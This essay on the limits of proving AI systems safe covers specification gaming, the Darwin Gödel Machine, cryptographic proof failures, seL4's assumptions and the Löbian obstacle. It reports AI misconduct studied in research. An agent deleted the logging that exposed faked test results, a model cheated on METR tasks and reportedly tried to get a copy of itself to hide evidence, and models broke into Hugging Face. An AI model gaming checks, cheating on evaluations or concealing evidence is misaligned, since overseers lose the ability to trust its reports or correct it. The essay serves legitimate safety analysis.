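Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, separated stability from direction in a series of blog posts in March 2010. He called a system steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He said that making a predictably beneficial AI would require working out both how to give an AI the goal of being beneficial and how to make it steadfast.

Goertzel sketched a design for the steadfast part, which he renamed GOLEM in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). A separate component, the goal evaluator, scores possible futures by how well they meet the goal. The rest of the system searches for better programs to run, better ways to predict their effects and better ways to search. A friend compared the evaluator to a traditional Chinese parent who watches a child grow up and keeps reminding the child of its original goals. Goertzel conjectured, without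 giving a proof, that such a system would provably keep its design while pursuing its goal, provided that the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware.

One reader objected that a mind wouldn't be generally intelligent if it couldn't overturn its own goals, as a person does when converting from religion to atheism. Goertzel answered with the example of a man whose only aim is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god asks him to invent things and cure suffering, he can be extremely creative in doing so. This answers the objection well, but the man would be just as creative in serving a cruel god.

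Goertzel thought people could probably prove an AI steadfast if a few of its parts were kept fixed. He expected more trouble from the evaluator, which would have to preserve the spirit of a goal as the world changed. A goal written in 1900 to keep horse manure off the streets would be met today, but it wouldn't cover exhaust fumes.

Goertzel also quoted a comment in which Yudkowsky said a proof of Friendly AI would show that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function, given its beliefs, and will preserve this property as it modifies itself. It would not prove that the outcome will be physically good. Goertzel called an AI with such a proof "internally" Friendly, and one that actually has good effects "physically" Friendly. He considered physical Friendliness even harder to prove, and regarded the internal kind mainly as a step towards it.

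### Four plans for a hospital

More power can turn a helpful system into a harmful one, as in this invented example. A hospital has 1,000 people waiting for operations and asks an AI to shorten the list. The AI scores each plan by how many names it removes. The last column gives each plan's actual value to people, which the AI never sees.

| Plan | Score | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
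| Open evening clinics | 40 | 8 |
| Share an operating theatre with a nearby hospital | 90 | 10 |
| Delete the waiting list | 1,000 | −500 |

The designers have proved that the AI always carries out the highest-scoring plan its search finds. This is true whether the search is weak or strong, but the results can be very different. A weak search finds only the first three plans, so the AI shares the operating theatre and does 10 units of good. A stronger search also finds the fourth, so the AI deletes the list and does 500 units of harm.

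A stability theorem would not help, because the AI with the weak search could rewrite itself to search better, keep its scoring rule intact, and become the AI that deletes the list.

Testing the weak version would be misleading too. Among the plans it can find, a higher score always means a better result, so the hospital would have good reason to trust the score. Yet a fairly small chance of finding the fourth plan is enough to make the AI worse than useless. If that chance is *f*, the expected value of using the AI is

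10 × (1 − *f*) − 500 × *f* = 10 − 510*f*,

which is negative once *f* is above about 2%.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) would class this as reward hacking. The hospital's count measures exactly what its designers meant it to measure, but that quantity is a poor guide to what they want. The designers could patch this case by forbidding deletions, but the AI would then take whichever remaining plan scored best.

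The example doesn't show how often this happens. If the fourth plan were a new surgical technique worth +500, a stronger search would be beneficial, and the same theorem would hold. To find out how often strong systems discover plans like the deletion, researchers have to study real ones.

### Test scores in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent mentioned earlier, is named after Schmidhuber's design but doesn't use proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help, so they tested each change instead. Even an extra tool, which seems like an obvious improvement for a coding agent, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another.

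Their system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary code wrapped around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code. The archive includes weak agents because some of them lead to better designs later.

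After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, up from 20.0% for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gains carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, and the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

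The researchers also tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, which during long tasks sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. They put special markers in the logs wherever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model was faking a result. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 and told the agents not to change the markers. One agent reached 1.67 by detecting fake results and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It removed the code that logged the markers, so the detector could no longer find the fake results that the model was still producing.

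This single run tested each agent on only three tasks, so it shows that agents can game the measure but not how often they do. The agents could not see the code that checked for fakes, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. The researchers caught the cheat by examining what the agent had changed, since that agent would have won on score alone.

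Going back to proofs would not have solved the problem. A true Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function might well prove, correctly, that deleting the markers raises the score.

Later systems have taken self-modification further than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which even the procedure for making modifications can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. Both may find high-scoring agents faster, which makes it more important that the score is right.

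### When cheating spoils the measurement

It was at least clear how powerful the hospital AI's search was. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could not establish this for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the model as the company's new flagship.

METR measures a model's time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

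| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals at software and research.

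The model did the same things in all three rows. The estimates differ because METR had to decide whether "success" meant passing the test or doing the task as intended. Even a measurement of power depends on a criterion, and a capable enough model may satisfy it without doing what the testers intended.

### Whether good aims come with competence

A fair objection is that modern AI isn't much like the hospital's system. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and then from people's judgements of its answers, rather than being given a single scoring rule and a list of plans. To help people well, it has to learn what they mean, and a model clever enough to think of deleting the waiting list would surely know that nobody wanted that. On this view, capable learned systems acquire good aims along with competence. Yudkowsky and his co-founders made a similar assumption in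 2000, but this version is more careful because it gives a reason for good aims and competence to go together.

If the view is right, more capable models should cheat less. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, Rogero (2026) found mixed evidence. More capable models cheated less on the SpecBench benchmark but generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except for the Claude models. A study by the software company Cursor also found more cheating among more capable models, except in the GPT family, though METR's worst case was a GPT model. MIRI is not neutral, since it campaigns to halt frontier development, but the studies come from several different groups and Rogero includes the result that goes against MIRI's case.

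Capable models probably do know what people want, but knowing this doesn't always change what they do. In a test published in 2025, METR found cheating in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, 80% when they plainly asked the model not to cheat, and 70% when they asked it not to "reward hack". In a later experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, set up conflicts between what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. OpenAI's o3 favoured what the program would reward, and did so more strongly as its training went on.

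More capable models can also do more harm in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. A weaker model with the same inclination would have been unable to break in and would have scored lower.

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from research at Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this other misbehaviour. A model's aims therefore seem to spread from one kind of situation to another, which gives some hope that good aims would spread too. But the method has known gaps, and nobody fully understands why it works. In the same research, training on human feedback removed the bad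 behaviour from casual conversations but left it in more complex tasks. The models' behaviour depended on what the training rewarded and how it was presented, and competence alone did not correct the bad behaviour.

A future model that hardly ever cheated would be better evidence that good aims come with competence, if people could be sure it wasn't hiding anything. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models seem much better behaved, because they may simply have learned not to get caught.

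## What a safety proof rests on

Suppose a team proved a direction theorem, giving it a mathematical argument that the outcomes its AI ranks high are good for people. The theorem would be about a formal description of the AI, so the team would still need reasons to believe that it holds for the actual machine. The specification must capture what people want, the model must describe the system accurately, and the hardware must behave as the model predicts. The axioms and other assumptions must also be true, and someone must have checked the proof correctly.

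Cryptographers have long experience with proofs like this, because attackers look for whichever premise is false. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) used examples from cryptography to explain why a proof of friendliness could never be a complete guarantee.

### A proof that doubles as an attack

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption system based on a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message using *n*, but decrypting it requires the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages efficiently without the primes could also find the primes efficiently. Nobody knows a fast way to find them for large *n*, so people called the system "provably secure".

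Nobody has proved that there isn't a fast way, though. *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2010) points out that an unconditional security proof for any public-key system would also settle P versus NP, a major open problem in mathematics. All existing security proofs for these systems therefore assume that some problem is hard.

Rabin's assumption has survived so far, but Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Suppose *n* is 77 and the attacker doesn't know its factors. She squares 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user's computer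 returns 45, she subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 likewise gives her the other prime, 11. The answers 10 and 67 don't help her, so she has about an even chance of success each time she tries.

Rabin's proof relies on the same calculation. It shows that anyone with a decryption machine could factor *n*, and in this attack the victim does the decrypting. The theorem is true, but it covers only attackers who have to decrypt messages without the victim's help.

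Koblitz and Menezes describe how a similar trick might work against a different system. Cynthia intercepts a rival's encrypted bid for a job with Alice. She disguises it by adding a random quantity and asks Alice to decrypt it, claiming it is an old message of hers that she has lost. Alice doesn't recognise it, so she decrypts it. Cynthia subtracts the random quantity and reads the bid.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher used error messages to attack an early version of RSA, another public-key system. Messages had to follow a set format, and the receiving computer reported an error when one did not. By sending altered messages and noting which ones caused errors, an attacker could gradually work out the original message. This version of RSA had no security proof, but a proof that ignored error messages would not have prevented the attack. Most security proofs also ignore side channels, which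 are leaks from the physical machine. Attackers have broken some systems by analysing the power a computer uses, or the radiation it gives off, while it runs the encryption program.

### Four pages of algebra

In these cases, either the proof was sound or there was no proof. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) contains a mistaken proof. One of the paper's schemes lets several people sign different messages in turn and produces a single short signature, with something like an e-mail address serving as each person's public key. The scheme's security depended on the assumption that a new and elaborate algebra problem was hard. The four-page proof was meant to support this assumption by showing that any method using only the basic operations of the algebra would take about √*p*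 steps to solve the problem, where *p* is a large prime. With *p* around 2¹⁶⁰, a usual choice, that is more than 10²⁴ steps.

About a year later, Hwang, Lee and Yung solved the problem with two queries. The attacker may ask for valid answers for some numbers, and then has to produce a valid answer for a new one. Hwang and his colleagues found that she can combine the answers for *m*₁ and *m*₂ into an answer for *m*′ by using weights that satisfy

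β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁/*m*₁ + β₂/*m*₂ = 1/*m*′.

If she has answers for 1 and 2 and wants one for 3, the weights are −1/3 and 4/3. The real calculation uses remainders after division by *p*, which is no harder for a computer.

According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof in effect assumed that attackers would make queries, try some hit-or-miss calculations and wait for a coincidence, overlooking that they could also do arithmetic and solve one or two equations. So the scheme depended on a false assumption, and the proof meant to support it was wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and published a corrected one, with a new assumption and a revised proof. MIRI's essay makes the small error of saying that the attack broke the other scheme in the paper, a mistake Koblitz and Menezes had also made before correcting it.

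Mistakes in proofs are fairly common, but the theorem usually turns out to be true, unlike the one about the signature scheme. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay collecting examples, repeats an estimate by an editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that most new results are true but perhaps half of their proofs are wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and all but one of the theorems survived without major changes. The essay suggests that mathematicians have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them, but it would be risky to rely on that sense for a new kind of machine.

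### What the seL4 proofs assume

A program that checks proofs should have rejected those four pages. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, used a proof checker called Isabelle/HOL to check that their code meets its specification. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs go down to the C code that programmers write and, on some processors, to the binary code that the machine runs. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work on binary code removed that assumption for the processors it covers.

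The project publishes its remaining assumptions. They include the following.

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
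- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers say they know this is false, because the proof does not cover timing.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that the seL4 kernel could stop programs in separate compartments from passing information to each other. The team warned that the proof might miss any part of the processor's state that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Anna Lyons found such a gap within a month, on the type of processor the team had used for the verification. The model left out a piece of state that the processor uses to coordinate access to memory, because the kernel never used it. The kernel did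 not clear this state when it switched between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another.

Hardware can also violate a formal model's assumptions. Formal models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, but "Row-hammer" attacks flip bits in a cell by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. Murray and van Oorschot note that this doesn't refute any theorem about the model, though the real computer is still vulnerable. They also give the example of code that checks whether an item is on a list before reading it. Until researchers published the Spectre attack in January 2018, an engineer could have proved which parts of the processor's fast memory this code would affect and reasonably believed the result. Spectre exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting what they will need next, which can make them read past the end of the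 list before the check has finished.

One response is to prove theorems that cover hardware and software together and include timing, as Chlipala argues in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*. If the description of the processor's instructions contains a serious mistake, engineers should discover it when they try to prove that the whole computer works. He also says that even a modest specification can rule out many attacks. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker writes past the end of a block of memory and may take over the whole program. Almost any theorem about the program's output would be false if this could happen, so proving such a theorem rules it out.

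This is an advantage for ordinary software, but it would help much less with friendliness. The hospital AI that deletes the waiting list could satisfy every modest theorem about its code. It would not crash or leak records, and it would output a valid but empty list.

### Ten steps and ten thousand

A longer proof need not be less reliable, however, and Yudkowsky's comparison with chip design relied on this strength. In a September 2005 mailing-list comment quoted in MIRI's essay, he explained that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure".

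A person checking a proof by hand might accept a bad step at any line, so the risk of error grows with the proof's length, as it does over a long chain of rewrites. A proof-checking program applies the same few rules at every line. If the rules are sound and the program has no bugs, it will not accept a bad step, so a longer proof is no riskier. A temporary hardware fault could still corrupt the check of one step, but engineers can run the check again on another machine.

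Chlipala explains that one small checker can handle proofs about network protocols, machine code and much else, so engineers don't have to trust a new program for each job. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proofs to focus on the assumptions about hardware and low-level code, which are much more likely to cause trouble than the checker.

When the steps share their premises, however, one false premise can undermine them all. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so even a perfect proof checker using Frege's axioms could have accepted a proof that an AI was safe and another that it was not. Such a contradiction is very unlikely in the logic used to verify seL4. But if an AI uses the same faulty model of its hardware to prove ten thousand rewrites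 safe, every proof has the same flaw.

### An assurance budget

In January 2005, Yudkowsky compared the assurance he wanted with Drexler's calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁶⁴ for a logic component, but he hoped for only about 90% confidence that the invariant matched human intention. The table's figures for the other premises are invented.

| Premise | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The specification matches what people intended | 10% |
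| The model describes the system accurately | 1% (invented) |
| The hardware works | 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| The axioms are consistent | One in a million (invented) |
| The proof check is correct | One in a million (invented) |

If a mismatch between the specification and the intention means failure, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however good everything else is. If success requires only that all five premises hold, the chance is between about 89% and 90%, depending on how far the failures overlap. Halving the chance of a wrong specification could add five percentage points, while making the proof checker a thousand times more reliable would add at most 0.0001 percentage points.

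The 10⁻⁶⁴ is less useful than it looks because it came from a calculation about a design, and the chance that the calculation left something out is far greater than 10⁻⁶⁴. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues more generally that errors in reasoning limit how sure anyone can be about very rare events. Yudkowsky wanted his model to allow for faulty transistors and mistakes in the chip's specification, and he wanted the system to survive any single flipped bit, but an engineer can only allow for a fault like row-hammer after thinking of it.

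The 90% was a rough target for a checking method that he had not yet worked out. Some mismatches might also be harmless, and if only one in three led to disaster, the limit would rise to about 97%. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone has enough data to assign reliable probabilities to premises like these, so the budget is more useful for showing where to direct effort than for predicting success.

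It also shows why Yudkowsky wanted proof. If a goal has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the figure given earlier, and a separate 90% chance of having been right to begin with, the chance of success is about 33%. A proof that removed the risk from rewriting would raise this to nearly 90%.

### What MIRI claimed for proof

MIRI argued in an essay that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain of the specification or the reasoning. It expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. MIRI wanted proofs to give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. It didn't expect to verify a whole AI, and suggested that engineers might verify only a top layer that controlled the rest.

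The essay also said that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" and that its author could find no example of Yudkowsky using it. In October 2014 MIRI added several passages to the essay that a reader had found. Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. Later that year he wrote that a mind able to make "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" was the only way he could see to aim precisely enough. These passages don't promise a complete guarantee, but it is easy to see how they gave people the impression that he was offering one.

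MIRI summed up its position by saying that an AI might work if people prove it correct, but "if we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work". The essay's examples support the first half well, since they show proofs failing for several reasons, but none of them supports the second. Most of the software in daily use has no proof of correctness, and much of it works well enough. Nor does a proof make a design safe. If a safe AI's designers lost their only copy of the proof, the AI would be just as safe, though they would have less reason to trust it.

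The best argument for the second half is that risk accumulates with each rewrite, but it holds only if the risk at each rewrite is independent and doesn't shrink. MIRI could have defended the claim that an unproved self-improving AI is very likely to fail if its rewrites carry such risks. "Definitely" also fits poorly with the rest of the essay, which calls proof a useful complement to testing.

The case for attempting a proof may be stronger than the case for insisting on a finished one. Murray and van Oorschot quote a view that the process of proving makes code more robust mainly by forcing people to understand the problem. On this view, even an incomplete proof is useful.

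### A hundred reviewers

Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, worried that people would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that it had formalised "safety" wrongly. This still happened often in cryptography after decades of research. He thought friendliness would be even harder to prove, and that researchers would not have decades to improve their methods. Asked why he compared friendliness to security and not to ordinary program correctness, he guessed that programs are easier to test and that their correctness is easier to define.

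Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this understated the danger. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with a formal argument for its friendliness, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the AI on, he estimated a more than 90% chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

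He admitted that he had no tight argument for this number, but he gave several reasons. The formal goal might not match the programmers' values, or it might match them perfectly but the values might be disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen. The AI might also have a faulty picture of the world that caused no trouble until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. Above all, he thought that complicated plans usually fail if people can't test and correct them.

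The hundred reviewers would have a good chance of spotting the missing algebra in the signature proof, because that mistake was in the argument itself. They would be less likely to notice a piece of processor state that the model left out. If they all shared the same mistaken idea of a good future, they might all approve it.

Yudkowsky hoped for a 90% chance that the specification was right, while Karnofsky put the overall chance of disaster at 90%. If both figures were correct, everything else would have less than a 12% chance of working. But Karnofsky believed that designing a friendly goal was probably beyond even the best team, so his real disagreement was with Yudkowsky's figure for the specification.

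In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one reader replied that not trying to build a Friendly AI would be even worse, because the result would then almost certainly be unfriendly. On this view, Karnofsky's objection depended on his having a safer alternative. He proposed a "tool" AI that would work out plans and show them to people without carrying them out, as Google Maps does with routes. Another reader objected that a failed attempt at friendliness could be worse than no attempt, because an AI with almost the right goal might keep people alive in a terrible world, while a completely indifferent one would kill them.

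Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) argued that a planning tool would need much of the same mathematics as a Friendly AI, because somebody would still have to turn the English phrase "show people good plans" into a specification. He borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. People might also have to trust a useful answer without being able to check it, such as a DNA sequence that the tool recommends for producing a cancer cure.

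This is a good argument that tools need safety research too, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky's 90% was too high. The claim that not trying would be worse is stronger if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, because raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10% would then be a huge achievement. If people can still choose to wait, a 90% chance of disaster is an excellent reason to wait, and MIRI has since come to favour waiting.

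## Why an agent cannot prove its successor trustworthy

The hope was that an AI could improve itself safely by proving that its rewrites were safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to describe a very simple agent that does this, and found that it could not approve even an exact copy of itself. An agent that reasons by proof cannot trust a successor that uses the same mathematical theory, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

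The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced Patrick LaVictoire's guide to why the institute's papers cited the theorem so often. In short, he answered that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

### Proofs about whole numbers

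A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Checking a proof requires no judgement, so a computer program can do it.

Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has a symbol for 0 and a symbol S for "the number after", so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(S(0)), and so on. Two of its axioms define addition:

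*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

From these, a proof that 6 + 2 = 8 takes only a few steps:

6 + S(S(0)) = S(6 + S(0)) = S(S(6 + 0)) = S(S(6)) = 8.

Two similar axioms define multiplication. The other important axioms are the induction axioms. If 0 has some property, and the number after *n* has it whenever *n* does, it follows from these axioms that every number has it.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a theory can prove something false without contradicting itself, just as a witness can tell a consistent but false story.

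In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a theory of numbers can also express facts about proofs. He gave every symbol a code number and combined the codes so that each statement and each proof became a single number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. "This theory proves the statement φ" means that some number encodes a proof of φ, and Peano arithmetic can express this just as it can express "an even prime exists". Logicians write □φ for "the theory proves φ". An agent that uses such a theory can therefore reason about what it, or another agent like it, can prove.

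### Two registers and $20

A small example shows how an agent of this kind works. The agent can set two registers, which are slots in a computer that each hold a number. It earns $20 if the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and loses $1,000 if it sets them any other way.

The agent uses a theory *T*, which contains Peano arithmetic and a description of this world. Its only rule, called its criterion of action, is to write a setting only after finding a proof in *T* that doing so will achieve the goal. If it finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone. It can write 2 and 6, because *T* proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It won't write 3 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 15.

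*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar agent with two parts. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback, which here would be to leave the registers alone. Even if the suggester is deceptive or badly written, the agent takes none of its proposed actions without a valid proof.

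Suppose this agent, the parent, can build a successor that searches for proofs faster but follows the same criterion of action and uses the same theory. Before handing over the registers, the parent wants to be sure that the successor won't lose the $1,000. The parent can accept the successor leaving the registers alone, since that loses no money.

The registers stand in for problems that the parent can't solve, so the parent has to approve the successor without predicting what it will write. This puzzle is easy enough that the parent could solve it and approve the successor after confirming that it will write 2 and 6, but then the parent wouldn't need the successor.

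Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that an author cannot work out what a much more intelligent character would do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and be effective at it.

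In logic, the principle restricts the form of the statements the parent proves. The parent may prove statements of the form "for every setting *b*, if the successor writes *b*, then …", but its proof may not depend on knowing which *b* the successor will choose.

### The line the parent needs

The parent can read the successor's program, so it has a natural argument for approving it.

1. The successor writes a setting only if it has found a proof in *T* that the setting achieves the goal.
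2. So for every setting *b*, if the successor writes *b*, then *T* proves "*b* achieves the goal".
3. For every setting *b*, if *T* proves "*b* achieves the goal", then *b* achieves the goal.
4. So any setting the successor writes achieves the goal, and if it writes nothing, the registers stay as they are.
5. So building the successor leads to $20 or $0, and never to a loss of $1,000.

Lines 1 and 2 come from inspecting the program, and lines 4 and 5 follow from the lines before them. But line 3 takes the parent from a fact about what *T* proves to a fact about the registers, and nothing in the successor's program can justify that step.

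Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema for *T*, the set of statements "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", one for each sentence φ. The schema can also cover a family of statements at once, in the form "for every number *n*, if *T* proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*) is true". The online post *AI reflection problem* describes this as the naive way to let an AI know that its own theorem-proving works as it should.

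The designers of the parent probably relied on the same five lines. They believe that *T* is sound, so they are willing to switch on an agent that acts only on proofs in *T*. Fallenstein and Soares would like the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that justified the agent. But the designers could assume that *T* was sound because they were arguing outside *T*, while the parent has to make the argument inside *T*.

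The parent can't prove line 3, even for settings that are obviously wrong. With 3 and 5, for example, it can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12. But to prove line 3 for this setting, it would also have to rule out that *T* contains a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. Since *T* already proves the opposite, such a proof would make *T* inconsistent. So the parent would have to prove that *T* is consistent, using only *T*.

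### Gödel's theorem and Löb's

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes it impossible for an agent to prove its successor trustworthy. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes Peano arithmetic and a computer can recognise its axioms.

Löb's theorem extends this to every statement. For any sentence φ, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* proves φ. In symbols:

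if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

Löb's theorem means that *T* can prove "if *T* can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that *T* can prove anyway. This seems backwards at first, because the claim seems modest and should hold whether or not a proof of the statement exists.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for theories that extend it.

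- Rule A: if *T* proves φ, then *T* proves □φ. Someone who has a proof can turn the act of checking it into a calculation, and *T* can carry out the calculation.
- Rule B: *T* proves that □(φ → ψ) implies □φ → □ψ. A proof of "if φ then ψ", followed by a proof of φ, needs only one more line to give ψ.
- Rule C: *T* proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is rule A again, but this time *T* itself proves it.

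It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding makes such sentences possible, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own source code. For any sentence φ, the coding gives a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". For example, if φ is "3 × 5 = 12", then *L* amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then 3 × 5 = 12".

Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following lines.

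| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 2 | *L* → (□*L* → φ) | What *L* means |
| 3 | □(*L* → (□*L* → φ)) | Rule A, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □*L* → □(□*L* → φ) | Rule B, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ) | Line 4, with rule B again |
| 6 | □*L* → □□*L* | Rule C |
| 7 | □*L* → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □*L* → φ | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | *L* | Line 8, which is what *L* means |
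| 10 | □*L* | Rule A, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, true or false, because they don't use the assumption. They show only that a proof of *L* would lead to a proof of φ. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from "φ is provable" to φ. That completes a proof of *L*, and φ follows.

Nothing in the table depends on what φ means. If *T* could prove line 3 of the parent's argument, it could prove that line for the setting 3 and 5. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that 3 and 5 achieve the goal, and so that 3 × 5 = 12. A consistent *T* cannot prove that 3 × 5 = 12, so it cannot prove line 3.

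Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a plain falsehood. LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the example 2 + 2 = 5. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is logically equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". A theory that proved the first statement would also prove the second, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

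### Adding the line as an axiom

If the parent can't prove that *T* is sound, its designers might add the soundness schema for *T* to its axioms. The parent would then use a new theory, which proves that *T* is sound but doesn't prove its own soundness.

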